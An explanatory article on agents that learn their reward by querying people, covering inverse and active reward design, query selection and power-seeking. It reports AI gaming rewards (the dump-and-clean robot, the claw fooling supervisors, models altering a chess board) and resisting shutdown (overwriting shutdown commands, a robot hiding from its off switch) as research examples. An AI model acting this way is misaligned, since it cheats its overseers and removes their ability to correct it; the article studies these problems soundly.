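# Agents that learn their reward function by asking people, and whether they seek less power

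## What is an agent that learns its reward by asking, and what would count as seeking power?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, whether or not it does so on somebody's behalf. Thermostats and robots both count. Designers usually give an agent a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each state or course of events, and the agent tries to maximize the total over time. An agent that learns its reward by asking starts with several candidate reward functions, asks a person which is better, and acts on what it has learned so far. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that such machines would stay under human control more reliably than machines with a fixed goal, because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to listen to them.

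### A robot that cleans a flat

For a robot that cleans a flat, a *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the robot stands, where the dirt lies, how full the bin is, and whether the power is on. The *actions* are the moves the robot can make, such as rolling forward, vacuuming, or tipping out the bin. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each action a probability. Planning means using a model of how actions change the state to work out which policy gets the most reward.

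Researchers bundle these parts into a Markov decision process, or MDP: states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, and either a horizon (how many steps ahead the agent plans) or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Under discounting, the agent maximises the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With γ = 0.9, a point ten steps away counts for about a third of a point now. With γ = 0.99 it counts for about nine tenths, so a γ near 1 makes for a patient agent.

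Suppose the designer writes the natural rule, one point for each unit of dirt the robot vacuums up. The flat holds twenty units, the robot collects one per step, and γ is 0.99. Cleaning the flat once and then stopping is worth 18.2 points. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example with this reward, in which the best policy is to dump the dirt back out and clean it up again. If emptying the bin takes one step, a robot that repeats the cycle forever earns about 95.7 points. The robot has planned perfectly, but the designer's rule was a *proxy reward*, which differs from the *true reward*, the reward function that would express what the household wants.

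A designer who notices the loop can subtract points for dumping dirt, but she will notice only the problems that her tests happen to reveal. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. Its designer, Alice, likes cheap flights but would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalises only price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. The agent never chose an overnight flight during testing, so she didn't notice that her reward function had no term for them. The next time, the agent buys a cheap overnight flight.

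In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call it *reward hacking* when a system earns high reward by exploiting such a gap. More capable systems tend to do it more, because finding the dump-and-clean loop takes skill at planning.

### Treating the reward as open

A *fixed-reward agent* optimises a single reward function that it treats as settled. A *reward-uncertain agent* holds a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it on evidence from people. It treats even a reward function written by its designer only as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer rewarded it for reaching a target and preferring dirt paths to grass, but didn't think about lava. If the robot knows that its tests contained no lava, it can infer that a reward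 function penalising lava would have led to the same behaviour in those tests. The lack of a penalty therefore gives it no reason to assume that lava is acceptable, and it can go round the lava or ask for help.

If an agent can't learn more about its reward, its uncertainty averages out and leaves an ordinary problem with a definite objective, as Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Say the cleaning robot finds loose papers on the floor. Clearing them away gains 4 points on one candidate reward but loses 10 on another, because they are somebody's tax records. If the robot gives each candidate a probability of one half, clearing the papers is worth −3 points on average, so it leaves them alone. A fixed-reward robot with a 3-point penalty for touching papers would do the same. In practice, the two robots differ when the uncertain one can keep getting evidence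 about its reward while it works. If the owner is in the next room and answers reliably, the robot can ask before clearing the papers. It then gains 4 points half the time and loses nothing the other half, an average of 2 before subtracting any penalty for asking.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which a user's feedback trains a model of the reward, and that model trains the agent. Developers of language models use a version of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A system trained this way has learned from people, but if it then pursues one learned estimate of the reward and no longer revises it, it is a fixed-reward agent, and its estimate is still a proxy. Ngo and colleagues cite a simulated claw that was trained with human feedback to grab a ball. It instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera,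 which looked to the human supervisors like a successful grasp.

People can give an agent several kinds of evidence about the true reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each kind as a choice the person made from a set of options, and the agent infers which reward functions would make that choice sensible. The paper's running example is a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it.

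- In a demonstration, the person steers the robot around the rug to its goal. She could have taken any route, so a single demonstration counts against many candidates at once, including those that favour the rug and those that penalise the goal.
- In a comparison, the robot shows her two routes and she picks one. If both end at the goal and only one crosses the rug, her answer is informative about the rug and uninformative about the goal.
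- With a rating, she scores what the robot did, or just approves or disapproves. Jeon and colleagues read disapproval as a preference for whatever she had expected the robot to do.
- In a choice among candidate rewards, the robot offers her two or more reward functions, perhaps one that weights speed heavily and one that weights a clean rug, and she picks the one that leads to better behaviour. A question of this type is a *reward query*.

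People also give evidence without meaning to. Someone who switches the robot off in a panic could have let it continue, so on this reading she preferred it doing nothing more to whatever it was about to do. Since people make mistakes, the agent also needs an assumption about how reliably they pick the better option. This is expressed by a number β, the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0, the person picks at random.

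### Power-seeking and hostility as behaviour

Power-seeking here means moving towards states from which an agent could achieve many different goals. Ngo and colleagues give acquiring resources, proliferating and avoiding shutdown as examples. Hostility means acting against people by resisting correction, deceiving or coercing them, or taking away their power to decide. Both definitions concern conduct and don't imply ill will. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about a system that manages a supply chain, which can gather control over resources without "wanting" power in any human sense.

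By this definition, a robot that rolls to its charger seeks a little power, because charging widens its options, but nobody minds. Seeking power is worrying when an agent keeps its options open in a way that leaves somebody else worse off.

Experimenters also have to rely on behavioural proxies. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on "scheming" by AI systems, describes two such experiments. In one, language models playing chess against a strong program sometimes altered the board in their own favour, especially after the experimenters told them that normal play could not win. In the other, models working through maths problems received a shutdown instruction midway and sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, in some cases against explicit instructions. The overwriting counts as resistance to shutdown in the sense used here, but we can't tell from it alone whether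 a general tendency to gather power caused it.

A machine can have a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody built it to. Russell made this point in his slides for a Future of Life Institute conference (2017): death is not bad in itself, but "it's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead." The robot that gets one point per unit of dirt earns 95.7 points under its best policy, but only 18.2 if its owner switches it off after the first clean. Its reward function has no term for staying on, yet it loses about 77 points by being switched off. Any reliable way to keep the owner from the switch, such as parking under the sofa, therefore raises its total if it sacrifices fewer points than that. The same reasoning applies to watering plants or sorting post, because a robot without power collects no further reward.

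More battery, computing power and money also help with most tasks. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the well-known extreme case of an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π, but which would still have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove potential threats. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is the general claim that some intermediate goals, including self-preservation and resource acquisition, serve a wide range of final goals. An agent can therefore end up working against people who hold the resources or the off switch, even if it has no attitude towards them.

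Researchers disagree about how much this thesis predicts. It has clear exceptions, such as a robot that loses a point for every second of noise and so does best by switching itself off. Leike and colleagues note that agents typically have an incentive either to avoid shutdown or to seek it. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the thesis mathematically, and in their version shutdown scores low because it removes options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity rests on a conjecture about resource accumulation that Turner's group does not defend at length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that many final goals would fare very badly in an existential catastrophe, so arguing that agents would resist shutdown catastrophically requires considerably stronger assumptions than arguing that they would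 resist it to some degree.

Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds "an element of truth" in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A cleaning robot is far from having such a chance, so the sofa example shows how the incentive arises but not how large it would be in a more capable machine.

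### Where the idea comes from

The technical starting point is Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that observed behaviour optimises. Ng and Russell considered the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). They also found that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, which remains a problem for the field. A function that gives zero to everything fits all behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Observation alone can't distinguish between these functions, which is one argument for asking people.

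Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their colleagues found two further problems in 2016. A robot that watches someone in the morning and copies her reward function will end up with a desire for coffee, when it should be making coffee for her. And a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, since she won't stop to show where the spare beans are. Their remedy was to model the person and the robot as players in one game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Later work, including Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, calls it an *assistance game*. Formally it is a tuple

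$$\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

with states $S$, separate actions for the human and the robot, transition probabilities $T$, and a discount factor γ. The new element is θ, a member of the set $\Theta$, which fixes the true reward. At the start, chance draws a state and a θ from the distribution $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees θ. Then both act, and both receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The robot scores well only when the human does, so it gains by learning θ and she gains by teaching it.

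Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example in which the best way to teach the robot differs from the best way to do the task. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, and the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the human considers only her own items, she makes two paperclips. A robot that assumes she is doing this concludes that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent between the two kinds and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

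So how the robot interprets the human's actions matters as much as whether it is uncertain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two block shapes. The robot assigns a probability to each shape and updates correctly, given its assumption that the person places blocks as though working alone. If it initially gives the wrong shape a probability above two thirds, no move available to her in the example stops it from completing that shape. A robot that expects her to choose moves to inform it avoids this problem.

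Russell presented the idea to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which proposes three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he contrasts this with the "standard model", his term for a machine with a fixed objective. He expects such a machine, once it is capable enough, to acquire resources and defend itself against interference. He writes that a machine that solves an assistance game has a non-negative incentive to let people switch it off and will generally defer to human control. Quanta Magazine (2020) made the stronger claim that AI will stay safe because it is unsure what people want and has to turn to them to find out.

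A "non-negative" incentive can be zero, so the theorem is much weaker than the slogan. Also, if resources and survival serve many goals, an agent that does not yet know which goal is right might have more reason to secure them than an agent that does. The claim to test is therefore that, given the same abilities and the same task, an agent that is unsure of its reward and asks people about it will seek less power, and oppose people less, than an agent that treats its reward as settled.

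## How does an agent ask about candidate rewards and learn from the answers?

*Inverse reward design*, the method behind the lava example, treats the reward function a designer chose as evidence that it led to good behaviour in the environment where she tested it, and of little else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people interpret speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we conclude that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all". Similarly, the agent considers which other reward functions the designer could have written and how it would have behaved under each in her tests.

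### From a choice to a probability

Most work in this area assumes that a reward function is a weighted sum of *features*, meaning measurable properties of what the agent does. For a flight, these might be the price, the number of stops, and whether it flies overnight. A reward function is then a list of weights, w. Alice's final weights for her flight-booking agent were −1 per dollar, −5 per stop, and 0 for an overnight flight, but the overnight weight in her true reward, r*, is −3.

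A *trajectory*, written ξ, is one complete course of behaviour, and π(ξ | w) is the probability that an agent optimising w will follow it. Inverse reward design assumes that a designer whose true reward is r* writes down w with probability

$$P(w \mid r^*) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid w)}[r^*(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid w')}[r^*(\xi)]\big)}$$

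We calculate the numerator by having an agent plan with w in the training environment and scoring the resulting trajectories with the true reward r*. The higher the average score, the more likely the designer is to choose w. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the score affects this choice.

This probability depends on w only through the behaviour w leads to, so the robot learns nothing from a missing penalty for lava if its tests contained no lava.

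The agent doesn't know r*, so it has to run the calculation backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(r^* \mid w) \propto P(w \mid r^*)\, P(r^*)$$

Here P(r*) is the *prior*, the agent's probabilities before it saw the designer's choice, and P(r* | w) is the *posterior*, its probabilities afterwards. Without the sum in the denominator of the first formula, a reward function that gave huge numbers to every trajectory would seem to explain any choice. Dividing by the sum makes the agent consider how much better the chosen behaviour was than the alternatives, so adding a constant to every trajectory's score makes no difference.

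But computing each term in that sum requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first samples a limited number of alternative reward functions. The second treats the designer as having given β demonstrations of the behaviour that w leads to, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. The better the agent thinks the designer is at designing rewards, the more demonstrations it assumes she gave.

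They tested both in a gridworld they called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. A robot that took the designer's reward function literally often drove into the lava. A robot that inferred a posterior and planned cautiously with it avoided the lava, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each cell. It did worse when the designer had defined her rewards on the output of a terrain classifier, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

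Avoiding lava is about the best such a robot can do, though. It knows that lava *might* be bad, but it can't find out whether lava is bad by thinking further about the same reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it will also avoid a giant pot of gold if its designer never mentioned gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve this problem.

### One question about a red-eye flight

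A year later, Mindermann and colleagues turned the inference into a series of questions, a method they called *active inverse reward design*. The agent goes through the following loop:

1. It holds a posterior over every reward function it considers possible.
2. It builds a small set of candidate rewards, called a query.
3. It plans with each candidate and shows Alice the behaviour that results in the training environment.
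4. Alice picks the candidate whose behaviour she likes best.
5. It updates the posterior with the formulas above, except that the sum in the denominator now covers only the candidates on offer. Then it builds the next query.

The agent chooses what goes in the set, so it can leave out the behaviour Alice likes best and make her compare options she would never otherwise choose. In the original reward design process, she only told the agent which flight was best.

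Suppose the agent already knows how Alice feels about prices and stops, but not about red-eyes (overnight flights). It thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a red-eye is worth $3 less to her than an otherwise identical daytime flight, and a 0.5 probability that it is worth the same. The agent offers her two candidate rewards that both ignore stops. With the first, it would buy an $8 daytime flight, and with the second, it would buy a $6 red-eye with the same number of stops. Alice would prefer the $7 nonstop flight to either, but the agent wouldn't buy it with either reward.

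If red-eyes cost her $3, the daytime flight is worth −8 to her and the red-eye −9, so the daytime flight is better by 1. If they cost her nothing, the red-eye is better by 2. With only two options, the likelihood formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{daytime}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

where Δ is how much better the daytime flight is for her. Rewards are in dollars here, so β is per dollar. Take β = 0.5, which makes Alice rather unreliable. She then picks the daytime flight with probability 0.62 if red-eyes cost her $3, and with probability 0.27 if they cost her nothing.

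Alice picks the candidate that buys the daytime flight. By Bayes' rule, the probability that red-eyes cost her $3 becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.62}{0.5 \times 0.62 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.70$$

If she had picked the red-eye, the probability would have fallen to 0.34. One answer from an unreliable person leaves the agent uncertain, but four in a row like the one she actually gave would raise the probability to about 0.97, provided that her mistakes are independent.

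Even so, the single answer can change which flight the agent buys. Before asking, its average estimate of the red-eye penalty was $1.50, so an agent planning with that average would have bought the $6 red-eye over the $8 daytime flight. The answer raises the estimate to about $2.09, just enough to make the agent buy the daytime flight.

### Choosing what to ask

The agent could ask thousands of questions, and Alice will only answer a few. Mindermann and colleagues choose the question with the highest *information gain*, the amount by which the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. For a query Q and earlier answers D, it is

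$$H[w \mid Q, D] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{r^* \sim P(r^* \mid D)}\, H[w \mid Q, r^*]$$

where w is Alice's answer and H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that comes to one bit for a fair coin toss. The first term is how unsure the agent is about what she will answer. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew her true reward, and this part is just noise in her answers.

In the flight example, the agent gives Alice a 45% chance of picking the daytime flight, so the first term is 0.99 bits. Its uncertainty about her answer would be 0.96 bits if it knew that red-eyes cost her $3, and 0.84 bits if it knew that they cost her nothing. These average 0.90, so the agent expects to learn about 0.09 bits from the question. Most of its uncertainty is about whether Alice will make a mistake. With β = 5, it would expect to learn 0.97 bits.

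How much the agent can learn also depends on the prices. If the daytime flight cost $16 instead of $8, Alice would almost certainly take the $6 red-eye on either hypothesis, and the agent would expect to learn only 0.006 bits from her answer. If the agent showed her two identical flights, it would have a full bit of uncertainty about her answer, but her choice would be random on either hypothesis, so the second term would cancel the first and the agent would learn nothing.

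A *discrete query* is any finite set of candidate rewards. To find the best set of five from a pool of 100 candidates, the agent would have to compute the information gain of over 75 million sets. Mindermann and colleagues instead start with one random candidate and repeatedly add whichever other candidate raises the information gain most, which takes about 500 evaluations. The agent also computes in advance the behavior that each of the 100 candidates leads to, so it doesn't have to plan while Alice waits.

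A pool of 100 candidates is enough even when the agent is considering a million possible true rewards, because the pool only has to produce a good variety of behaviour for Alice to judge. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, but here it lets the agent drop most of them from the pool and lose few behaviours. The agent still updates its probabilities over all million possible rewards.

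Discrete queries can be hard to answer because two candidates may differ on a dozen features, with some differences favouring one and some the other. Mindermann and colleagues therefore designed a second type, the *feature query*, in which the agent fixes most of the weights and leaves one or a few for Alice to set. They imagine her moving a slider for the red-eye penalty and watching the chosen flight change. Because the other weights are fixed, she only has to find the setting that gives the best behaviour in front of her, not a "true" weight that is right in every situation.

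A single slider covers many candidate rewards. To calculate information gain, the agent considers nine values for one free weight, five each for two, or three each for three, which gives 9, 25 or 27 candidates. Choosing a feature query takes more computation because the agent also has to find good values for the fixed weights. In these experiments, choosing each question took a few seconds on one graphics processor.

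### What the 2018 experiments found

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two small problems. In the first, the agent picked one of 100 flights, each with 20 randomly generated features. In the second, it moved around a ten-by-ten grid with walls and 20 objects, some "hot" (worth approaching) and others "cold" (worth avoiding). In both, the agent asked 20 questions about a single training environment. The researchers measured its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it earned than an agent that knew r*, across 100 environments it had never seen. In most experiments, it started with a million possible true rewards, all equally likely.

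A program answered the questions in place of a person. It simulated Alice's choices using the likelihood formula with β = 0.5, and the agent assumed the same value, so the agent had an exact model of how its simulated designer made mistakes. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that β would need tuning in a real application, because the agent learns less than it could from each answer if β is too low and reads too much into the answers if β is too high. These results therefore show how much the agent can learn when its model of the person is correct.

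In ordinary inverse reward design, the designer effectively chooses from every available reward function at once. Mindermann and colleagues compared this with choosing from small random sets, limiting the full set to 10,000 reward functions so that the computation was feasible. The full set did better after one question, but after as few as five questions, the small sets led to lower regret in new environments. Repeating the full-set question 20 times didn't close the gap.

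An agent can learn more when a person chooses from a small random set of reward functions than when the person can choose any of them. A person with free choice keeps choosing whichever one behaves best in training, and once the agent has a good idea of which that is, hearing it again teaches it very little. A small random set usually leaves out the best option, so the person has to decide which of several flawed behaviours is least bad, and each decision reveals something about a trade-off. Suppose the person never makes mistakes and there are 100 reward functions that all behave differently. Naming the best one conveys at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Pairwise comparisons can eventually reveal the complete ranking, which can convey up to log₂(100!), or about 525 bits.

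Choosing the small sets by information gain worked much better than choosing them at random. The advantage grew over the 20 questions, because a random question rarely addresses the few uncertainties that remain near the end. The greedy shortcut did as well as a search through 10,000 random queries. For feature queries, optimising both the free features and the fixed weights gave the best results, but optimising only the free features did nearly as well.

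Mindermann and colleagues then tried a *nonlinear* true reward, with hundreds of terms for interactions between features. For example, Alice might mind a stop more on an overnight flight, which a weighted sum of separate features can't express. They still let the agent ask only about linear candidates. This worked because an agent optimizing a linear candidate can choose an overnight flight with a stop, and Alice judges that flight by her true reward, whatever its form.

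This works only if the agent considers nonlinear true rewards. When it wrongly assumed that Alice's reward was linear, its posterior narrowed as usual, so it appeared to be learning, but it became confident in a wrong answer and its regret in new environments stayed high. This seems more worrying than ignorance, because the case for reward-uncertain agents rests on their uncertainty. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a related limit in a simulated human–robot system. Choosing questions actively sped up learning, and helped relatively more when the answers were noisier, but progress levelled off where the reward model couldn't represent the nonlinear parts of the person's preferences.

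### Showing trajectories instead of rewards

The better-known way to ask someone about a reward function is to have them compare two behaviors, without mentioning reward functions. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of trajectories of a simulated car in traffic and asked which they preferred. Their system generated the trajectories itself, within the limits of the car's physics, and chose each pair to be as informative as possible. It converged on the desired reward faster than versions that didn't choose questions actively or didn't generate their own trajectories.

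Comparisons are especially useful where people can't demonstrate what they want, as with a robot arm that has many joints. Even when people can give a demonstration, it may not show what they want. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) cites an earlier finding that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but prefer one that drives more defensively.

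Sadigh and colleagues measured how informative a question was by *volume removal*, the share of the possible weights that they expected the answer to rule out. In Basu and colleagues' version, the expected volume removed by a two-way comparison works out as

$$1 - P(A)^2 - P(B)^2$$

where P(A) and P(B) are the agent's predicted chances of each answer. This is highest, at 0.5, when the agent has no idea which answer is coming. The question about the $8 and $6 flights scores 0.494, and showing Alice the same flight twice scores 0.5. Volume removal therefore ranks the useless question slightly above the useful one, because it doesn't subtract the noise in her answers.

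*APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for preference learning, notes that later researchers found volume removal to be ill-posed and switched to information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two methods and found that information gain needed less data in simulation. In two tasks, participants also significantly preferred the behaviour that information gain produced.

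Mindermann and colleagues argue for asking Alice about rewards instead of trajectories, even though she judges rewards by watching the behavior they produce. There are usually far fewer reward functions than trajectories, and designers have often put a lot of work into choosing good features, so good questions should be easier to find among rewards. A slider also lets Alice choose among hundreds of rewards without being overwhelmed, which would not be possible with a set of trajectories. And each trajectory she sees is optimal for some reward function, so it makes more sense to her than random movement would.

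These arguments are plausible, but Mindermann and colleagues didn't compare the two methods experimentally. The likelihood formula uses only the behaviour that each candidate reward leads to. So if Alice is choosing between two candidates, and each always produces a single trajectory, the question is mathematically the same as asking her to choose between the two trajectories. The methods do differ in the slider and in how the agent searches for questions.

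Several trajectory methods have moved towards reward queries. Basu and colleagues took all their driving trajectories from 19 plausible reward functions in 40 environments, so their users were "essentially comparing reward functions". They also asked which feature was most responsible for each preference. In a pilot with a few real users, they estimated β at 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 when they added the feature question. At these values, a user choosing between two options whose rewards differ by half a unit would pick the better one 69% and 94% of the time, respectively. The feature question accounts for only part of the gap, because their algorithm also chose pairs that differed on fewer features, which are easier to compare.

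The system in *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) samples reward weights from its current posterior, keeps a diverse subset, and computes the best trajectory for each. It then shows the person the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. An outer search also varies the environment, for instance by moving objects on a table or changing the surface of a road.

This second step addresses a weakness that Mindermann and colleagues had pointed out in their own method. If a feature never appears in the training environment, no choice of behaviour there can reveal its weight. For example, an agent in a world without lava can't learn about lava by asking about behaviour in that world. It can ask about lava if it can simulate a world that contains it, but someone must first give the simulator a way to represent lava.

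Tung and colleagues also tested CRED on people, which the 2018 work had not done. They assigned 25 participants a preference to express, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from electronics, and let each method ask six questions per task. They measured the correlation between the learned reward and the assigned one. On the tabletop task, the median correlation was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for trajectories from random behaviour in random environments, and 0.51 for a method that explored around its current best guess. On a delivery route, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. The differences were statistically significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. Participants found CRED's questions less mentally demanding.

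So real people can answer this kind of question well enough for an agent to learn from six answers. But the participants were told what to want, whereas Alice has to work out her own preferences and may not have noticed that she has one about red-eyes.

### Asking only what matters

An agent that chooses questions by information gain treats every weight as equally worth knowing. It can waste questions on things that the person has already taught it or that will never affect what it does.

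*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the first kind of waste. The robot starts with demonstrations from a person who couldn't attend to everything at once. For example, she may have kept a coffee cup well clear of the laptop but paid little attention to how close it came to people. The robot uses patterns in the demonstrations to detect which features she handled consistently, and a language model to guess which features are irrelevant to the task. It then edits its prior by keeping what it learned about the laptop, discarding what it seemed to have learned about distance to people, and pushing the weights of irrelevant objects towards zero. With this new prior, the same information-gain formula favours questions about distance to people. The robot also tells her which feature it is unsure about, so that she pays attention to it when she answers.

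In simulation, the edited prior improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the prior and the explanation each helped, and combining them helped more. The approach depends on sorting the features correctly. When the robot explains what to focus on, it assumes that the person's answer reflects only those features, so if it has wrongly classified a feature as irrelevant, none of these answers can correct the mistake.

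*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the other kind of waste with a robot that has four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be optimal. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so her opinion of those two foods can't affect which route is better. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

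Their method follows the same reasoning. The agent samples reward functions from its posterior, finds a good policy for each, and picks the two policies whose difference in value it is most unsure about. It then asks the question most informative about that difference. In simulated tasks, including driving, the method did as well as or better than earlier methods with significantly fewer questions.

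An agent can also choose questions by how much it could lose by acting on the wrong reward function. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes a maximum-regret rule from earlier work. The agent looks for two plausible reward functions such that acting on one would lose a lot if the other were true, and shows the person the best trajectory for each. This is close to a reward query. For Alice's two flights, buying the red-eye when she minds red-eyes loses $1 of value, and buying the daytime flight when she doesn't mind them loses $2. If the daytime flight had cost $16, the agent would have bought the red-eye under either reward function, so the regret would have been zero and it would not have asked.

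Ellis and colleagues generalise the idea by letting the designer specify when two reward functions are similar enough, for example when they rank trajectories in the same order. The agent then stops trying to distinguish between such functions. They report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that transfer to new domains. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive an exact formula for a rule that values a comparison by how much the agent's best choice should improve after that one answer. The rule often beat existing ones on their benchmarks, though they also present a case where it does poorly.

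Asking only what affects the decision requires the agent to know which decisions it will face. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) studies how to learn the weights that different stakeholders give to the aims of a transplant policy when the available policies change over time. A guarantee of low regret on today's options generally doesn't carry over to tomorrow's, so the paper aims to recover the weights themselves, because an accurate estimate of them still applies when the options change.

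The same goes for Alice. If every daytime flight on sale costs at least $4 more than the red-eye, her feelings about red-eyes can't change what the agent should buy, so an agent that asks only about what matters now won't ask about them. If the airline then cuts the difference to $2, the agent buys the wrong flight. Ellis and colleagues can reduce this risk by telling the agent what kind of situations to prepare for, but this helps only if the designer can describe them. The designer in the lava example couldn't, and an agent in that position should probably ask a few extra questions to learn more about the reward than its current choices require.

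## What does the agent do while it is still unsure?

A household robot can't wait for its owner to answer every question it might have before it does anything. For much of its working life, it will have several candidate rewards in its posterior, and it will have to act on them, ask another question, or find something harmless to do. This uncertainty should make it more careful than a robot with a settled goal only if it expects to learn more or its planning rule penalises risk.

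### Uncertainty that no evidence can reduce

Russell's point that uncertainty averages out when no more evidence can arrive has a short proof. Suppose the robot gives each candidate reward r a probability P(r). If it follows a policy π, its expected total reward is

$$\sum_r P(r)\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \bar r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad \bar r(s,a) = \sum_r P(r)\, r(s,a)$$

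Here r̄ is the *posterior mean*, the average of the candidate rewards, each weighted by its probability. The two sides are equal because the policy leads to the same trajectories whichever candidate is right, so we can average over the rewards before or after adding up the steps, with the same result. Since r̄ is itself an ordinary reward function, a robot that maximises expected reward ranks every policy exactly as a fixed-reward agent given r̄ would. If that agent would park under the sofa to keep its owner away from the switch, the uncertain robot would too.

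If the candidate weights for lava in Lavaland are spread evenly around zero, their mean is zero, and a robot that plans for expected reward drives straight through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot averse to risk.

The equality fails once the robot can watch somebody whose behaviour depends on the true reward. If its policy is to ask its owner what she wants and then do it, its trajectory depends on her answer, so no single average reward function can replace the candidates.

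### When a question is worth its cost

Say the robot finds a box of old clothes in the hall. Its owner may have packed the clothes to give away or brought them down from the attic to wear again. The robot can donate the box (A), unpack it into the wardrobe (B), or clean around it (C).

| Action | She wants the clothes gone | She wants to keep them |
|---|---|---|
| A: donate | 10 | −8 |
| B: unpack | −8 | 10 |
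| C: clean around it | 3 | 3 |

At even odds, donating and unpacking are each worth 1 point on average, so the robot cleans around the box for 3. If it could ask her and get a reliable answer, it would earn 10 either way. It should therefore ask if the question costs less than 7 points, counting her time and any delay. The difference is the *value of information*:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a) \mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a)]$$

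Let p be the probability that she wants the clothes gone. Donating is worth 18p − 8 points, which is more than cleaning around the box is worth when p is above 11/18, or about 0.61. Above that threshold, a reliable answer is worth 18(1 − p) points, the chance that the robot is wrong times the 18 points it would lose. At p = 0.9, donating is worth 8.2 points, so the robot donates the box without asking unless asking would reduce its score by less than 1.8 points. At p = 0.99, the limit is 0.18 points.

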